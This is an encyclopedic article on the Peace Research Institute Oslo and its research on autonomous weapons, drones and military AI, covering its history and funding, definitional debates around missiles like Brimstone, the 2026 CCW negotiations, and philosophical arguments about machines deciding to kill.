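# The Peace Research Institute Oslo and its research on military AI, drones and autonomous weapons

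## The institute and the terms of the debate

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) is a private, non-profit research institute in Norway. It studies the conditions for peaceful relations between nations, groups and individuals, and was one of the first institutes to make peace its subject. Most of its staff work on civil war, peace processes, migration and related topics. Since the early 2010s, some have also studied drones, weapons that attack without a human approving each strike, and the wider use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Their work includes proposals for regulating autonomous weapons, research on the ethics of soldiers who work with software in combat, studies of drones in aid work and at borders, and statistical forecasts of armed conflict.

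### From department to institute

PRIO began in 1959 as a department of the Norwegian Institute for Social Research. Its first director, the mathematician and sociologist Johan Galtung (1930–2024), is the founder most people remember. Andersen's *Pioneer and Patron of Social Science and Peace Research* credits Erik Rinde, the law graduate who had set up the parent institute in 1950, with founding the department together with Galtung, Ingrid Eide and Mari Holmboe Ruge. Sources disagree on the founding date. Galtung's autobiography gives January, Tønnesson's *From Controversy to Excellence* gives 25 May, and PRIO recounts a librarian's search of the parent institute's archive that points to a board meeting on 29 May.

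The department took its present name in 1964, when it began receiving state funding. In 1966 it separated from its parent organization on friendly terms and became an institute with its own board, which Rinde chaired. Galtung left in 1969 for a new professorship at the University of Oslo.

Galtung wanted an empirical science of peace. *Johan Galtung at 90* (Gleditsch, 2020) is an insider's account of the programme by Nils Petter Gleditsch, a sociologist who joined in 1964 as Galtung's research assistant and later headed the institute. The aim was to find relationships that hold across many conflicts, which meant defining terms precisely enough for researchers to count things and test hypotheses. Galtung suspected, for example, that contact between poor countries ran through rich ones, so that a traveller between two Latin American capitals might have to change planes in Miami. For his first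 degree, Gleditsch went through a thick book of airline schedules and recorded which countries had flights between them, while left-wing friends wondered why he was not writing about Vietnam.

Galtung founded the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964, and in its first editorial he also called for "peace search", meaning "an audacious application of science in order to generate visions of new worlds". In 1969 he widened the definition of violence to include "structural violence", deaths caused by how a society distributes its resources, as when people starve although there is enough food.

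Galtung later moved away from the search for regularities and came to see PRIO as too conventional and too close to Norwegian government policy. When Gleditsch polled the staff in 2020, more than 60 per cent said Galtung had little or no importance for their work. PRIO nevertheless continued its quantitative research. The most-cited article by anyone at PRIO, from 2002, presents a dataset of armed conflicts since 1946, compiled with Uppsala University in Sweden, that includes a conflict in any year with at least 25 battle deaths. Håvard Hegre, once Gleditsch's assistant, now leads VIEWS, the conflict-forecasting system that PRIO runs with Uppsala.

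### Money and leadership

In 2025 PRIO had an average of 112 employees and an income of 163.6 million Norwegian kroner, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Årsrapport 2025 for forskningsinstitutter omfattet av retningslinjer for statlig grunnbevilgning* (2026), an annual report on institutes that receive a state core grant. The grant supplied 16.1 per cent of PRIO's income. Another 24.3 per cent came from abroad, much of it from European Union research programmes. The institute made an operating loss of 4.6 million kroner, which financial income more than covered, and said it had won somewhat less new project money in recent years.

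Gleditsch treats the source of the core grant as a measure of independence, noting that it has always come through the education ministry and the Research Council, never through the Foreign Ministry. That is a fair point, but the core grant is only about a sixth of the budget. Researchers must raise most of the rest project by project, and PRIO's *Funders* lists the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Defence among the major sources. This matters more for an institute that studies weapons than for one that studies a subject like migration, though it does not show that either ministry has shaped a finding.

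Henrik Urdal stepped down as PRIO's director in 2025 after eight years. Nina Græger took over on 1 July with a four-year contract but left after ten months. PRIO announced that she and the chair of the board had concluded there was "a misalignment" over the institute's strategic direction, but did not explain it. Her deputy, Haakon Gjerløw, became acting director and still had that title in late September 2026, according to news items in PRIO's *Haakon Gjerløw*.

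### Listening stations and small arms

PRIO's interest in military technology is much older than its interest in AI. In the early 1970s Gleditsch began investigating American navigation stations on Norwegian soil, a story he told to the historian and former PRIO director Hilde Henriksen Waage in *A Social Democratic Peace*. A submarine needs an outside signal to fix its position precisely enough to aim a long-range missile well. Gleditsch first suspected Omega, whose radio waves pass through seawater, but it was too inaccurate for targeting. He and Owen Wilkes, a researcher from New Zealand, found that the Americans had built two stations of another system, Loran-C, to help their nuclear-armed Polaris submarines fix their position. Gleditsch later copied a classified government report on the affair and passed it to a publisher. The defence minister declared that its publication did not endanger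 national security, and nobody went to trial.

This case is easily confused with the one that did end in court, which concerned electronic listening posts. Prosecutors had charged Ivar Johansen, a peace activist, with breaching national security by working out where Norway's military intelligence stations were. The defence called Gleditsch and Wilkes as witnesses, and they set out to show that anyone could find this information. They worked backwards through old telephone directories until the entries for "defence stations" disappeared, and so learned when each station had opened. They visited the sites and looked at the antennas from public places. Then they compared what they saw with military handbooks, technical journals and hearings in the US Congress.

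Their 1979 report described stations that Norwegians operated but that the United States had initiated and fully paid for. Most gathered radio signals and other electronic information, and one, at Karasjok in the far north, registered fallout from nuclear tests. The two researchers also hypothesised that one station tapped the radio traffic of foreign embassies in Norway. According to a May 1981 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, the stations also monitored the movements of Soviet submarines. Gleditsch argued in his defence that the Soviet Union had long known about the stations and only Norwegians had not.

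The prosecution relied on what Norwegian lawyers called the puzzle principle, which held that putting together public and harmless facts could produce a picture that the state was entitled to keep secret. Norwegian courts had accepted the principle in 1954 and 1968, in cases against Soviet spies. Applying it to researchers who published their results was more contentious, and by 1981 some politicians and newspapers had come to see it as a problem. The case was a poor test of the principle because Gleditsch and Wilkes had also photographed and sketched the antennas, in breach of a 1914 law on military secrets that Gleditsch admits he had never read. The court therefore did not have to decide whether using only open sources would have been illegal.

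Oslo City Court convicted both men in 1981, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1982. Gleditsch (2015) writes in *Surveillance Under Control?* that the penalty was a fine and a suspended prison sentence, and in the interview with Waage he says the sentence was six months. Two of the five Supreme Court judges wanted them to serve time. Most of the detail here comes from one of the defendants, who would naturally stress how open his sources were. But he concedes the point about the photographs, which hurts his case.

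The affair was dangerous for PRIO. The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* pointed out shortly before the trial that the Norwegian government had itself financed the research. Most of PRIO's tenured researchers publicly criticised the report, and someone suggested that Gleditsch take unpaid leave. He sometimes wondered whether the institute would close, but it kept its public funding.

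The link between the listening stations and PRIO's present work on autonomous weapons is indirect, since Gleditsch's own research moved to the economics of disarmament and then to whether democracies fight each other. PRIO's work on the trade in small arms, such as rifles and pistols, is a firmer link. Between 2001 and 2017 Nicholas Marsh ran a PRIO project that kept a database of the global trade in small arms and light weapons, according to *Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO)*, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the institute and its arms specialists. The project, which closed when its funding ran out, was part of a joint initiative with the Norwegian Red Cross and Norwegian Church Aid to keep such weapons out of places where people were likely to misuse them.

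Marsh was still running the database in 2014 when he wrote a policy brief on how to define and regulate autonomous weapons. He came to the subject from arms control, where researchers ask who sells what to whom and which rules would bind them. Colleagues have come to military technology from other backgrounds. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher of military ethics, has led a project on AI in armed conflict. Ilaria Carrozza studies China's exports of AI and surveillance technology, and Bruno Oliveira Martins, a lawyer by training, studies security technology and how institutions govern it. PRIO also lists a project, due to run until the end of 2028, on governments in Asia that use AI for authoritarian control.

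### Whose views are PRIO's?

Claims in PRIO's research, such as Marsh's proposed rule for autonomous weapons or Reichberg's worry about soldiers' judgement, are usually best credited to the person who made them rather than to the institute. Researchers mostly think up their own projects and find the money for them, as Gleditsch explained to Waage, and their conclusions are their own. The 1979 report is the extreme case. Two men at PRIO wrote it, and most of their senior colleagues disowned it.

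Reports for ministries call for a little more care, because the client has a say in the question. PRIO (2026) announced that the Foreign Ministry had awarded it four framework agreements for 2026–2030, under which the ministry can commission analyses. One of them covers emerging technologies in international politics and development. The researchers are still free to reach their own conclusions, but a ministry's interests can influence what they study. Around 1980 the Foreign Ministry was keen on linking disarmament to development aid, which made funding available, and Gleditsch published two books and several articles on the economics of disarmament with colleagues at Statistics Norway. He now thinks that linking disarmament to aid was a dead end.

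PRIO owns the *Journal of Peace Research* and *Security Dialogue* and runs their editorial offices, but it does not necessarily agree with what they publish. Oxford University Press took over publishing both journals from Sage on 1 January 2026. Galtung founded *Security Dialogue* in 1969 as the *Bulletin of Peace Proposals*. According to PRIO's *About the journal*, its reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. Martins is now the journal's editor-in-chief, and two PRIO colleagues, Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert and Kristoffer Lidén, are deputies. An earlier editor-in-chief, Mark Salter, worked at the University of Ottawa.

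Two articles from 2017 show how far the journal can depart from PRIO's own tradition. One is "Securing with algorithms", Louise Amoore and Rita Raley's introduction to a special issue, which discusses the software that states use to sift intelligence data, screen travellers and direct police patrols. Amoore and Raley argue that this software helps determine who is identified as a threat, rather than just carrying out a decision somebody has already made. They conclude that judgement and responsibility no longer belong only to an official or a state.

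Lauren Wilcox, in "Embodying algorithmic war", takes a similar approach to drones. Her main case is an American attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010, which killed 23 people after a drone crew had followed their vehicles. Wilcox disputes the hope, held by defenders of such weapons, that better sensors and more data will take prejudice out of targeting. She argues that ideas about gender and race remain part of the process, because people and programs still have to read bodies on a screen and sort them into categories such as "military-age male". Her close reading of one attack can show how such categories enter a decision to strike, but not how often they lead to a wrong one, which is the sort of question the young Galtung would have asked.

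These three authors taught at universities in Britain and the United States and were not on PRIO's staff. Their articles are evidence of what the editors of *Security Dialogue* consider worth publishing.

### The basic vocabulary

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The definition does not mention AI, so a simple automatic device might count as an autonomous weapon. An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon that relies on AI for some part of finding, tracking, choosing or striking targets, whether or not a human approves the strike. Many AI-enabled weapons are therefore not autonomous weapons.

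Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human's role in terms of a loop. If a drone that can recognise tanks finds one and waits until an operator approves the attack, the operator is *in the loop*. If it will attack unless the operator stops it in time, the operator is *on the loop*. If the operator launches it towards an area and has no further say, the operator is *out of the loop*. The same drone with the same software could work in any of these ways, and a change of settings might be enough to switch between them, so it is hard to tell from the outside which kind of weapon a state has.

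A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. It need not be attached to a weapon. The human is formally in the loop, but an officer who gets hundreds of recommendations a day, with little time to check them, may end up approving all of them.

That worry lies behind the phrase "meaningful human control", the demand that humans keep real control over the use of force. Almost everyone in the debate can support it, partly because its meaning is disputed. It could mean that a human must approve every attack, or that a commander must understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do and must limit where and for how long it operates. A drone that finds and attacks tanks over an empty desert for ten minutes, without a human approving each attack, might meet the second standard but would not meet the first.

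States have argued about these terms mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty of 1980. The convention is a framework. Its rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and states can add new ones. Talks on autonomous weapons began under the convention in Geneva in 2014. The parties work by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new protocol.

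## Defining and regulating autonomous weapons

When the Geneva talks opened in May 2014, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had spent a year calling for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its members had not yet agreed exactly which weapons those were. Shortly before the talks, Marsh (2014) addressed this problem in the policy brief *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*. The brief grew out of a seminar at PRIO that January and was part of a project on technology in humanitarian work. Marsh took the campaign's goal as given and examined what the campaign would have to do to achieve it.

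### Stigma and need

Marsh begins with what he calls a pragmatic theory of humanitarian disarmament, meaning arms control that aims to reduce human suffering rather than manage the affairs of great powers. In his experience, a campaign for such a treaty has to stigmatise the weapon by showing that it causes unacceptable harm, for instance to civilians. It also has to persuade governments that they do not need the weapon, because they must give it up voluntarily, usually along with any right to develop, stockpile or trade it.

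Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions stressed that these weapons go on killing long after the fighting has ended. They also argued that armies had alternatives, that the weapons' original role had disappeared, or that using them was so abhorrent as to be counterproductive. Marsh contrasts these cases with nuclear weapons. No sensible person doubts the harm they do to civilians, but the nuclear states keep them because they think they still need them.

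This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, based on two successes and one failure. Later events suggest that Marsh was right to stress need, but also that a campaign can win the argument about need and later lose it. In *1C*, a Norwegian statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, the diplomat Nina Selmer voiced concern that countries were leaving the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Several of those countries border Russia. Their governments have decided that they need these weapons, which are as dangerous to civilians as before.

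Marsh points out that a government can hardly call an autonomous weapon essential before anyone has built it, so an early ban should meet less resistance. But an unbuilt weapon has no victims, and the landmine campaign relied heavily on victims. Much also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. A broad definition covers missiles that armed forces already own and value, while one narrow enough to reassure those forces may cover nothing.

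### Four definitions and one missile

One of the four definitions Marsh compares comes from Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and prominent critic of these weapons. He defines a fully autonomous lethal robot as one that operates in an open and unstructured environment and uses sensor information to move, select targets and fire without human supervision. Human Rights Watch, in a 2012 report, described a robot that can select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, counted a weapon as autonomous if it could select and attack targets on its own after somebody had activated it.

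The British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in 2011. It required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to grasp a situation as well as a human would. Such systems would "in effect, be self-aware". Sharkey objected that no such technology existed or was likely to exist in the foreseeable future, and that a machine with far less than human abilities could choose targets on its own.

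Marsh tests these definitions on Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005. It is a "fire and forget" weapon, meaning the crew can launch it and then do something else, such as escape. The missile's radar scans the area ahead, and its software compares each echo with a stored signature of the intended type of target. The missile rejects cars, buses and buildings and keeps searching until it finds a match. Before launch, the crew can program it to start searching only after it has passed over friendly troops, or to accept targets only inside a set area.

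Brimstone easily fits Heyns's definition, because launching it counts as activation and nobody intervenes afterwards. It also fits Sharkey's, though one could object that the environment is not fully "open" when the crew has limited the search area. Read literally, Human Rights Watch's phrase "without any human input" would exclude Brimstone, because a crew programs and launches it, but it would also exclude every other weapon that somebody has to switch on. Marsh reasonably takes the phrase to mean input after launch and concludes that Brimstone meets the definition. The Royal Air Force itself described the missile as "fully autonomous".

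Brimstone does not count as autonomous under the Ministry of Defence's definition, because it can tell a tank from a bus but cannot judge what anyone intends. Yet the same 2011 doctrine said Brimstone "probably" achieves some autonomous operation in certain environments. The ministry was using "autonomous" in two senses, and only the stricter one would have mattered in a treaty.

The missile's combat record is more directly relevant to the campaign's concerns. Its designers intended it for use against columns of Soviet armour in the Cold War. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each attack until impact, so a missile that chose its own target was no use there. The ministry urgently ordered a version with a second, laser-guided mode, in which the missile flies to a target that an operator has picked. British aircraft used the original radar-guided mode in Libya.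 In the first reported case, on 16 September 2011, they fired 24 missiles at a convoy and destroyed seven or eight vehicles.

Marsh notes that, like Brimstone, some anti-ship missiles search for their targets, because a ship can move a long way while a missile flies 100 kilometres or more. One of his examples is the Joint Strike Missile, made by Norway's Kongsberg Group, which is half state-owned. Kongsberg advertised the missile as able to recognise targets autonomously and identify a ship's class.

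### A threshold that exempts every real weapon

Marsh finds a paradox in the British definition. A treaty based on it would ban only machines with a human-like understanding of their surroundings. No weapon in service in 2014 came close to that, so all of them would have stayed legal. Campaigners want a ban largely because machines cannot make the ethical and contextual judgements that people make, but a machine that met the definition presumably could. The treaty would therefore allow every machine that lacks the judgement campaigners are concerned about.

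Marsh feared that some governments would support a ban on these terms to gain credit while giving up nothing, and that practical concern is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument depends on why someone wants a ban, since people who think no machine should decide to kill a human, however good its judgement, would still have a reason to ban machines above the threshold. Sharkey's expectation that human-like cognition would remain out of reach was also more plausible in 2014 than it is today.

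Marsh did not propose a definition of his own. He thought negotiators might have to exempt some existing missiles even if they counted as fully autonomous, though he called creating such a loophole a difficult decision. He also warned campaigners that their image of robots roaming the battlefield and deciding when to shoot did not match existing autonomous weapons, which were missiles with sensors and one narrow task. He expected most future ones to be similar, and thought it would be hard to rouse the public against such a mixed and unglamorous collection.

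### Later definitions and the war in Ukraine

Brimstone is hard to classify as simply autonomous or not, because the same missile can be used with different degrees of autonomy. In Libya, the crews had presumably seen the convoy and decided to attack it, so the missiles selected only which vehicle each would hit. If the crews had fired them into an apparently empty valley to destroy any tank that appeared, they would have left much more of the targeting to the missiles.

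American policy depends on this difference. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as Heyns. But it classes many fire-and-forget missiles as "semi-autonomous" if a human has selected the target or group of targets and the missile is likely to find only those. Marsh does not discuss the directive, although it had already created the kind of exemption he thought a treaty might need.

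Norway made a similar distinction within weeks of his brief. Its opening statement at the Geneva talks, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), set aside "highly automatic" weapons already in use, on the ground that tight limits in space and time kept them under meaningful human control. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that search for, identify and attack targets without operator intervention or such control. A Brimstone missile confined to a small area would probably fall outside this definition. An anti-ship missile that flies 100 kilometres before it starts searching for a target is a less clear case, and the statement does not specify how tight the limits must be. It also relies on the phrase "meaningful human control", which the PRIO philosopher Jovana Davidovic has criticised.

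States were slow to agree on definitions. *Keeping Control* (2021), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warned that governments were misunderstanding each other because they used the same terms for different things. British policy was still based partly on the 2011 doctrine and a 2017 successor.

By then drones were becoming a better test of the definitions than Brimstone. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that Ukraine had used a small drone, the Saker Scout, on a limited scale to find and attack Russian targets without human help. Its maker said the software could recognise 64 types of military object. The drone would count as an autonomous weapon under Heyns's and Sharkey's definitions but not under the 2011 British doctrine, which illustrates Marsh's point. The recognition software is also a modern counterpart to Brimstone's stored signature, as he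 would have expected, although it runs on the kind of flying robot he thought campaigners focused on too much.

The evidence for such strikes is thin. The 2023 report relied on the manufacturer, which had a commercial interest. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had been used a few times in conflict zones but not widely deployed. Many Ukrainian drones are less autonomous, with the pilot choosing the target and the software steering only the last stretch. Wreckage does not show whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

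Whatever the exact number of strikes, the war has made it harder for Marsh to persuade people. In 2014 campaigners could say that nobody needed autonomous weapons yet. But jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so an army under heavy jamming now has an obvious use for a drone that can finish an attack alone.

### Advice to the Norwegian government

Norway has long promoted humanitarian disarmament, but it also borders Russia, belongs to NATO and makes missiles, so it has reasons to want good weapons as well as strong rules. PRIO researchers have tried to get the government to discuss these two interests together.

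In June 2021 PRIO and the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society groups, held a webinar to review Norway's position on military robots and drones likely to come into use within five to ten years. PRIO listed among the speakers Reichberg, Carrozza, a representative of Amnesty Norway, and Richard Moyes, whose British organisation had done much to popularise the idea of meaningful human control. Stai and Martins (2021) summarised the discussion in *Norway's Policy on Emerging Military Technologies*. They describe weak regulation as a security risk and an operational problem for Norway, but also as an opportunity for it to do more arms-control diplomacy. Marsh had concentrated on what a treaty should cover, while Stai and Martins argue for a broader debate and want armed forces, governments, international institutions and civil society all to take part in regulating the technology.

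The Defence Ministry funded PRIO's *Digital Competence for Defense (DigiComp)*, a project led by Reichberg that ran from November 2021 to October 2022. PRIO worked with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Norwegian Council for Digital Ethics. The researchers set out to learn which digital skills the armed forces lacked, whether their digital training included enough ethics, and how new technology would change decisions along the chain of command. For comparison, they planned to look at similar efforts in the US armed forces, NATO and the European Defence Agency.

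According to PRIO, the report found that the Norwegian military was changing quickly into "a digital age fighting force" and urged it to build ethical reflection into every stage, from designing a system to training its users. The main recommendation was a national advisory forum to examine the ethics of military AI. The ministry convened a seminar on the report, and PRIO co-chaired it. The armed forces, the defence research establishment, the procurement agency, Kongsberg's defence company and the defence sector's existing ethics council all sent representatives.

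There is no evidence that the ministry (Forsvarsdepartementet) created the forum. Its AI strategy, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren*, published in October 2023, would have been a natural place to announce one. *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, from nordics.info, calls the strategy the first in Scandinavia devoted wholly to military AI. Of the eleven ambitions in the summary, the closest to PRIO's proposal is a plan for arenas where the bodies that develop and use AI can exchange expertise and experience, but PRIO proposed a panel to advise on ethics. The ministry made itself responsible for following up the strategy, mainly through instructions to its agencies.

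The strategy contains principles for responsible use, some of which resemble the DigiComp report. Norway's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025) repeats these principles, including a requirement that operators have enough training to notice when a system behaves abnormally. But NATO adopted a very similar list in October 2021, the month before DigiComp started, so the resemblance is weak evidence that PRIO influenced them.

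### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

One of Norway's principles restates a duty in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews. Reichberg moderated a PRIO panel on how to apply this duty to AI, with speakers from King's College London and the office of Norway's Director of Public Prosecutions.

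When PRIO announced the panel, it identified two difficulties, one of which is autonomy. Reviewers can test how far a shell's fragments fly and how often it lands where the gunner aimed it, and leave the choice of target to the gunner. If the weapon selects its own targets, reviewers also have to predict what it will select in places where nobody has tested it. Their verdict may then be valid for a desert or the open sea but not for a town.

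The other difficulty is that developers keep updating machine-learning software, so a review has no obvious end point. A drone that passed in March may recognise targets differently after an update in June. The ministry could repeat the review after each update, which would be slow, or forbid updates in the field, which would lose much of the advantage of using software. It could also decide beforehand which changes are big enough to need a new review, but a small change to a model can have effects its developers do not expect.

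Even a very good system of reviews would have limits, because reviewers apply existing law and answer to their own government, and most states publish little or nothing about the results. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. The governments in Geneva were divided over whether existing law is enough or states need new prohibitions.

### Geneva in November 2026

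In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument. Under its Dutch chair, the group revised a "rolling text" from session to session. By the end of the last session, on 4 September 2026, 76 states had declared the text a good enough basis for negotiations, and 130 supported a legally binding instrument in general. These figures come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign. Of the 76 states, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

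The CCW works by consensus, so majority support is not enough to start negotiations. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the subject at the coming review conference then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

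The review conference ran into the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed during the final night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft on screen at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the headline reflects that position. However, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News also describes a softened agreement that does not commit states to binding rules.

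States have agreed to spend two more years developing rules but have not settled whether those rules will be binding. In Løvold's view, Russia and the United States got what they wanted, since both had preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to treaty negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The agreement sets a date of 2028, but the consensus rule will still apply then.

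Norway (2024) told the expert group that the elements the group drafted should be fit for a binding treaty, and backed a "two-tier" approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. By October 2025 it considered the rolling text a sufficient basis and wanted the review conference to move states towards negotiations. A year later it called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", as quoted by Løvold. Norway was one of the more active delegations at the experts' session in March 2026, but it did not join the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation.

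Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves. Norway led such a move after CCW talks on cluster munitions stalled in 2006. It invited willing states to Oslo, and a ban was ready for signature there in December 2008. This route fits Marsh's theory, in which a ban needs a coalition of states that can do without the weapon, but not the consent of every military power. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the main developers of these weapons, though campaigners would hope that the stigma affected them anyway.

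Nothing in the public record shows that PRIO shaped Norway's position or the Geneva text. The Norwegian statements of 2014, 2024 and 2025 do not mention the institute or its researchers. In 2024 Norway cited the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty and a paper it had written with six other European countries. The timing of Marsh's brief and Norway's first statement suggests a possible link, but many governments wanted to protect existing weapons, so Norway could have taken this position without PRIO's influence. PRIO does have access to the government. Eivind Vad Petersson, a state secretary from the Foreign Ministry, was listed for a PRIO panel about AI in war, and the Defence Ministry paid for a report and convened a meeting about it. PRIO's researchers may have changed minds in unrecorded conversations, but no one appears to have taken up the advisory forum, the one specific proposal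 whose outcome can be checked.

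## The ethics of battlefield AI and the human role

PRIO's philosophers have asked whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, and how working with such machines affects soldiers. Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse set out the arguments on both sides in a 2021 book chapter.

### Soldiers without fear or rage

The main argument for autonomous weapons comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, angry or vengeful. A robot has no such feelings, so if well programmed it could follow the laws of war more strictly than people do. It could also move closer to check a target, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. And it could aim to disable when a soldier under stress would shoot to kill. The philosopher B. J. Strawser adds that developing such weapons may be a duty if they are likely to save many lives.

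Engineers could try to make a machine "well-programmed" by writing the rules in advance, but it would still have to recognise which rule applies. Reichberg and Syse borrow the example of a robot that must prevent harm to people and sees a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier. Engineers could instead train the machine on examples until it acquired good habits, roughly as children do. In 2021 the two philosophers thought this was still a long way off.

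Even perfect obedience to the law might not make an autonomous weapon's actions ethical. In *Tools of war and virtue*, PRIO doctoral researcher Sigurd Hovd (2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. In 2004 Scharre was in a sniper team near the Afghan–Pakistani border when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, which technically made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A robot that followed only the laws of war would have been permitted to shoot. Programmers could add a stricter rule about children, but they would have to anticipate the case.

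### Four objections and their replies

Aristotle held that nobody can deduce the right action from general principles, because circumstances vary too much. A good person also needs a will set on the good, which directs their attention to what matters in a particular situation. He called this combination practical wisdom, and Thomas Aquinas later described a military form of it. On this view, no machine can replace a soldier, because a machine has no will, however much it knows. Arkin's supporters can reply that a weapon does not need practical wisdom as long as it behaves better than the soldiers it replaces, many of whom also lack it.

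Other critics defend the emotions that Arkin wants to remove. Mercy can stop a soldier from carrying out a cruel order, and people often feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. A robot that a hacker had reprogrammed to massacre civilians would have no feelings to make it hesitate. But soldiers who are capable of mercy are also capable of rage. It would take data to know whether civilians would be safer without both emotions, and these critics offer only examples.

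Two American authors, Johnson and Axinn, argue that killing by machine violates human dignity. They compare a robot to a high-tech mousetrap, which they consider acceptable for killing a mouse but not a person. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a related argument that a soldier can respect an enemy even while killing him, if he attacks only because that enemy is himself a threat. Reichberg and Syse reply that this view suits an age of chivalry better than modern war. By the same reasoning, high-altitude bombing and roadside bombs would also be wrong, though few people want to ban their use against soldiers.

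Johnson and Axinn allow an exception for defensive weapons, such as a gun turret that fires at anyone who enters a marked zone after clear warnings. Reichberg and Syse think this exception undermines the argument. If death by machine violates a person's dignity, a warning does not change that. If the warning is what makes the killing acceptable, soldiers on a battlefield have been warned too, because they know the enemy may attack them there. By that reasoning, the whole battlefield is a marked zone, and an offensive weapon that attacks only combatants is also acceptable. Johnson and Axinn could answer that anyone can stay out of a marked zone while a conscript cannot avoid the war, but their objection would then be about choice rather than machines.

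The remaining objection concerns risk. The political theorist Michael Walzer made famous the view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side is in the right. One explanation is that each threatens the other and so acts in self-defence. An army that sends only robots puts none of its soldiers in danger, so it seems to lose this justification. Arkin hopes that robots will eventually fight only robots, but Reichberg and Syse expect that a government whose robots had lost would keep fighting with human soldiers, unless it had agreed in advance to surrender. Some philosophers reject Walzer's view and think the just side may fight without risk. James Cook, of the US Air Force Academy, warns against romanticising risk. The objection also applies to remotely piloted drones, so it is not specific to autonomous weapons.

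### What general-purpose models change

Reichberg and Syse assumed that machine intelligence would stay narrow for the foreseeable future, and that AI was a tool that could not set goals. Several of their points depend on these assumptions, including their doubts that a machine could tell a surgeon from an attacker, notice whether someone was afraid or angry, or make an exception to its orders. Current general-purpose models can often interpret such a scene, and they sometimes refuse instructions that their developers trained them to treat as harmful, so the claim that a machine can only carry out its program rigidly is out of date. But the ability to make merciful exceptions also allows terrible ones, and testers cannot try every case. Unpredictability, which the 2021 chapter also raised, is now a greater practical worry than rigidity.

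The objections about dignity and risk still hold, because they would apply even to a perfect machine. The argument about practical wisdom also holds, since a machine can be good at many tasks without having a will, but it matters less in practice if the machine's conduct is hard to tell from a wise soldier's. The authors' view of responsibility holds up less well. They trace any wrongdoing to the people who design or use the tool, which is harder when software chooses its own intermediate goals.

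### The soldier's character

The chapter ends by discussing the people who use the machines. Virtue ethics is the study of the character traits that enable people to act well, and armed forces already train soldiers in traits such as courage and prudence. Reichberg and Syse conclude that automation makes virtue more important, because people still have to decide when to trust the software, and they may lose the judgement this requires if it does most of their work. One could argue instead that virtue becomes less important, because engineers can give machines rules but not virtues. Reichberg and Syse seem right, but virtue ethics gives limited guidance, since an officer who tries to be prudent still has to work out how many minutes to spend checking a target.

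These questions shaped a project that Reichberg led from 2020 to 2023 with a grant from the Research Council of Norway. According to PRIO's *Warring with Machines*, the project aimed to produce moral guidelines for physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning. Its visible results are mainly academic, including a collection of journal articles that PRIO paid for but did not edit. The project's members disagreed. Don Howard, of the University of Notre Dame, has defended autonomous weapons, and Hovd's article criticizes a theory of ethical deskilling by another member, the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

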